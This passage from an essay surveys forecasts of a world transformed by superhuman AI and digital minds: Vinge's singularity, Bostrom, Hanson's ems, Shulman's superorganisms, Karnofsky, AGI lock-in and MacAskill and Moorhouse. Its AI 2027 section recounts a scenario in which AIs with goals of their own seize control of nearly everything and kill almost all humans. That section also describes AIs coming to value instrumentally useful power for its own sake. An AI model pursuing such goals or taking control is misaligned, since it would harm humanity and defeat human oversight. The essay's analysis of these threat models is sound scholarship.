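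Vinge also warned of an arms race. If two countries each believed that the first to build a superhuman mind would win for good, they would spy on each other and take greater risks as they got closer to building one. He thought that a very fast transition during such an arms race "might be a real extinction event". A government could act on this warning without knowing anything about what superhuman minds want, because the mistakes he describes are made by humans.

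### Why try to steer?

Vinge's warning conflicts with the strong claim, taken literally. Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that if we could know nothing about the world after the singularity, we would have no reason to try to bring it about in a desirable way, because we could not predict the consequences of anything we did now.

Standard decision theory makes the argument exact. The expected value of an action is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability given that action multiplied by its value:

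EV(action) = Σ P(outcome, given action) × V(outcome)

Suppose a government can either rush to build a superhuman mind or spend five years testing it first. If the future is completely unpredictable, the government must give each outcome the same probability whichever it chooses. The expected benefits are then equal, so testing is a waste of money. But if testing raises the chance of a good outcome even from 50 to 51 percent, the government has a reason to test, and a strong one if the stakes are high, even if it doesn't know what living in that outcome would be like.

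Bostrom's argument shows that hardly anyone who worries about superhuman minds can consistently believe the strong claim. Vinge, for example, hoped for a slow transition because he thought it "ever so much safer", so he must have thought that the probabilities depended on what people did. The argument doesn't prove that the strong claim is false, because the future might still be impossible to steer.

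### Did "unknowable" end inquiry?

In 1998 Hanson also complained that Vinge's word "unknowable" had become a mental block that kept many clever people from thinking seriously beyond a certain point, and that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried. He asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. Hanson quoted Sandberg, who had said that discussions often ended with the remark that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity, just as some religious believers end them with "It is the Will of God". Sandberg himself was criticizing the idea of transcension, which he considered more dangerous than a prediction horizon because it encourages a feeling of helplessness.

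Vinge replied that he liked to speculate about what superhumans might be like, despite his intuition that they were unknowable. He found it fun, and he thought that in a slow transition it would be "a matter of life and death that we do so". He said he had invented the Zones of Thought partly to have somewhere to play with the possibilities.

This is a fair defence of Vinge but not of his fans. Nobody seems to have measured how many people gave up on the subject because of him, and there are other reasons for its neglect. In his review *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em*, the political scientist Paul Musgrave (2016) remarks that universities have departments of history but none of the future. All our evidence about human societies comes from the past, so scholars had good reason to avoid studying the future long before Vinge wrote about it.

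### Does Hanson's detail give false precision?

Musgrave thought Hanson's book showed what social science could contribute to understanding the future, although its details were "(amply) debatable". He also mentioned the common worry that theorizing about the future is like playing tennis without a net. A forecaster who fills hundreds of pages with claims that nobody can check may come to feel very skilful without ever being proved wrong.

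Detail can also mislead readers. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the suspension would follow. The second group gave higher probabilities because the invasion made the suspension easier to imagine, even though two events together can't be more likely than either one alone.

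Hanson told Fitch that readers of fiction often find a story's main idea more plausible because of details that provide no evidence for it, and that he worried about persuading people in the same unfair way. He defends his approach by saying that he offers each detail as a weak guess and almost never combines several to reach a further conclusion. Readers can therefore reject one detail and keep most of the book, which suits a baseline meant for other people to vary.

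The arithmetic partly supports Hanson. Suppose a book makes 31 independent predictions, each with an 80 percent chance of being right. The chance that all are right is 0.8^31, or about one in a thousand, but a reader should still expect about 25 to be right. So Hanson can consistently give his whole forecast odds of less than one in a thousand and still think most of its details are worth having.

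Hanson's predictions aren't independent. Nearly all of them assume that engineers can't redesign ems, and many assume light regulation. If engineers learn to edit minds, dozens of the predictions could fail together, just as a single doubt about whom people would copy led Caplan to reject several. The forecast's reliance on a few assumptions is therefore a bigger problem than its level of detail.

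In the 1998 debate, Mitchell Porter proposed dealing with this problem by listing the questions on which scenarios differ and making a grid with a cell for every combination of answers. Ten yes-or-no questions would give 1,024 cells. Vinge liked the idea, though he observed that scenario planners often do better with three or four cases. Hanson has described one cell in great detail, and a planner would also want at least a sketch of the neighbouring cells, starting with the one where engineers can edit ems.

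### From ems to superorganisms

Carl Shulman wrote *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) while he was a visiting fellow at MIRI. He starts from Hanson's economics, in which copying drives wages down to the cost of hardware, and asks which emulations would survive in such a market.

His answer depends on how much an employer could gain by deleting workers. People work much better at some times than at others, so an employer could save an em in its best state, copy it for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on any task shorter than about an hour. Ems who cared mainly about their own survival would resist, while ems who cared more about their group would agree.

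Competition would then favour the ems willing to sacrifice themselves. Suppose a computer rents for 10,000 dollars a year, and every em earns just enough to pay for one. If the self-sacrificing ems become productive enough to earn 12,000 dollars, they can offer up to that much for computers, and the others can no longer afford the computers they need to exist. The market would fill with what Shulman calls superorganisms, groups of related ems whose members are ready to die for shared aims.

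Such groups might also fight differently. Shulman imagines a country that can destroy its rival in a surprise attack but would lose 90 percent of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. Ordinary people would each face a 90 percent chance of death, while a superorganism could replace its lost copies as soon as it had built new hardware. The same loyalty could make treaties easier to enforce, because joint teams of inspectors could be reset regularly to a saved state, which would keep their loyalties from changing and stop them from passing on secrets.

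Shulman therefore applies Hanson's method but arrives at a scenario where much of Hanson's psychology no longer applies. He thought competition could produce ems with "quite inhuman values", unless people chose and trained the early ones carefully or some central power controlled the competition. He goes no further, calling the paper "a very brief sketch" of one aspect of em evolution.

Hanson answered Shulman in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*. He argued that property, contracts and trade would provide most of the same gains. An em need not be devoted to a group to agree, before its creation, that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its computer. He also observed that organisms and small teams share values much more fully than nations do, and argued that it is hard to keep values the same across a large system because its parts adapt to different circumstances. A group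 that kept making new copies from one saved worker would also lose most of what earlier copies had learned on the job.

This is a good argument against a civilisation-sized superorganism but a weaker one against smaller superorganisms, and Hanson conceded that em organisations might be somewhat larger than ours. The spurs in his later book, who accept that they will end after a few hours' work, are fairly close to Shulman's self-sacrificing copies.

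### Digital people and lasting institutions

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the funder Open Philanthropy, returned to the subject in 2021 with *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*. He took much of his inspiration from *The Age of Em*, though he found the book "overly specific" in many places and didn't expect a real world of digital people to have much in common with it. He kept Hanson's main assumption, supposing for the most part that digital people would be just like us except that they could be copied, run at different speeds and live in virtual surroundings.

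Karnofsky also expected digital minds to improve social science. Someone who wondered whether to take up meditation could make a copy of themselves, let it meditate for several years at high speed, and compare it with a copy that hadn't. Today's researchers need large groups of volunteers for such comparisons because no two people are alike. If Karnofsky is right, ems might soon find out which of their customs were useful and abandon the rest. That would weaken many of Hanson's predictions about em customs, which assume that present customs will continue.

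Karnofsky's other main departure from Hanson concerns how long a society might last. Digital people need not age or die, and whoever controls their virtual world could program it to return to an earlier state if something forbidden happened, such as a change of ruler. He found this disturbing because it could make a dictatorship permanent, but the same method could protect human rights. He said the outcome could be very good or very bad and didn't predict which. He later admitted in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that his discussion of this "lock-in" had been "pretty hand-wavy".

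Shulman and Bostrom discuss the ethics of such a world in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). They consider minds that are designed rather than copied, some of which might get far more happiness than a human from the same resources. A moral theory that counts everyone's happiness equally might then require people to give these minds everything they own. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which the minds get 99.99 percent of all resources and humans get 0.01 percent. If digital minds made the economy a million times larger, the human share would still be a hundred times everything people have today. The argument uses Hanson's kind of economics without his assumption that the minds stay human. It mostly concerns how people should treat such minds if they exist, and leaves open what the minds would do.

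*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defends the idea of lasting institutions more carefully. It argues that human-level AI would make it possible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values, and to build institutions that competently pursue them for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors interpret the founding rules differently. AI systems could store the founders' aims exactly, and might consult emulations of the founders about what they meant.

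Digital storage makes this more plausible. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of changing between inspections. If the institution keeps three copies and uses the majority value, an error survives only if at least two copies change, which has a chance of about three in a trillion. With five copies, the chance falls to about one in 100,000 trillion. The remaining dangers would come mostly from outside, for example a rival power or an alien civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution is feasible, but they do not claim that anybody is likely to build one.

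Their conclusion is nearly the reverse of Vinge's. If they are right, superhuman minds could make the far future more predictable than it is now, but this would help later observers much more than it helps us. Suppose a single coin toss decides which of two sets of values rules forever. Before the toss, a forecaster can give each set only a 50 percent chance of ruling in the year 3000, the same as if the coin were tossed again every year. But she can also predict that the same values will rule in 2900 and 3000. After the toss, anyone who has seen the result can forecast which values will rule in both years.

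### Scenarios for superhuman AI

Most analysts now expect digital minds to come from AI companies rather than brain scans. Like Hanson, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a concrete scenario full of numbers, but about the kind of minds Vinge described. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become better than the best humans at every mental task within about a year. In one of the two endings, the AIs have goals of their own, gain control of nearly everything and kill almost all humans in 2030.

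Kokotajlo and colleagues called forecasting such events "an impossible task". They compared it to predicting the course of a third world war, but with an even larger departure from past cases. They considered their forecast much better grounded up to the end of 2026, because until then they could mostly extend straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, in their forecast, AI speeds up AI research, and an error in one month carries over into the next. They thought the changes they placed in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, in about ten weeks or about five years. As of December 2026, this less certain period is about to begin.

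They could still reason about limits within that period. Suppose the cost of training a certain model would halve every year with human researchers, and AI made research a hundred times faster. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days. If human researchers would have run out of improvements after five to ten halvings, the AIs would reach the same limit in 18 to 37 days.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that the writers wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at their chosen level of detail (Filan 2026, *50*). They couldn't simply write down the most likely event for each month, because the resulting story would be unlikely as a whole. If something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, the most likely month is always an ordinary one, but the chance of three years without anything extraordinary is only about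 one in three. Lifland thought they had probably still included too few surprises.

The AIs' goals were the hardest thing to forecast. AI 2027 listed several possibilities and built its story on the one judged most likely, in which the AIs come to value for their own sake things that are useful for almost any goal. Lifland remembered giving this a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. Yet he regarded the story's outcome as "overdetermined" once everyone deferred to AIs with the wrong goals, and the biological weapon in the story is just one way it might happen. This is another case of Vingean uncertainty, with more confidence in the result than in the steps leading to it. That confidence depends heavily on the assumption that the AIs' goals conflict with ours, which is disputed.

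Writing out the details showed the forecasters how hard it would be to arrange a long pause. They tried for a while to write a happy ending in which the world slowed down for long enough to be confident that its AIs were safe, but they could not find a version that seemed politically realistic. In the hopeful ending they published, the leading company has only a few months, and its safety measures happen to work. A vaguer forecast might have let them assume a long pause without noticing the difficulty.

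William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought took a less detailed approach in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, and they ask what problems that would cause for institutions that still work at human speed. If history ran ten times faster, for example, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They list challenges that the resulting society would have to meet, without trying to describe that society. These challenges include new weapons, extreme concentrations of power, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space.

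Their list also has an entry for challenges that nobody has thought of yet, which is a large concession to the view that there is a horizon. MacAskill and Moorhouse deal with the problem by separating what people must decide early from what can wait. If superhuman AI turns out to be trustworthy, people can leave many questions for it to help answer. But they can't leave it the question of who controls the first such systems, because somebody would already control them by the time they could give advice.
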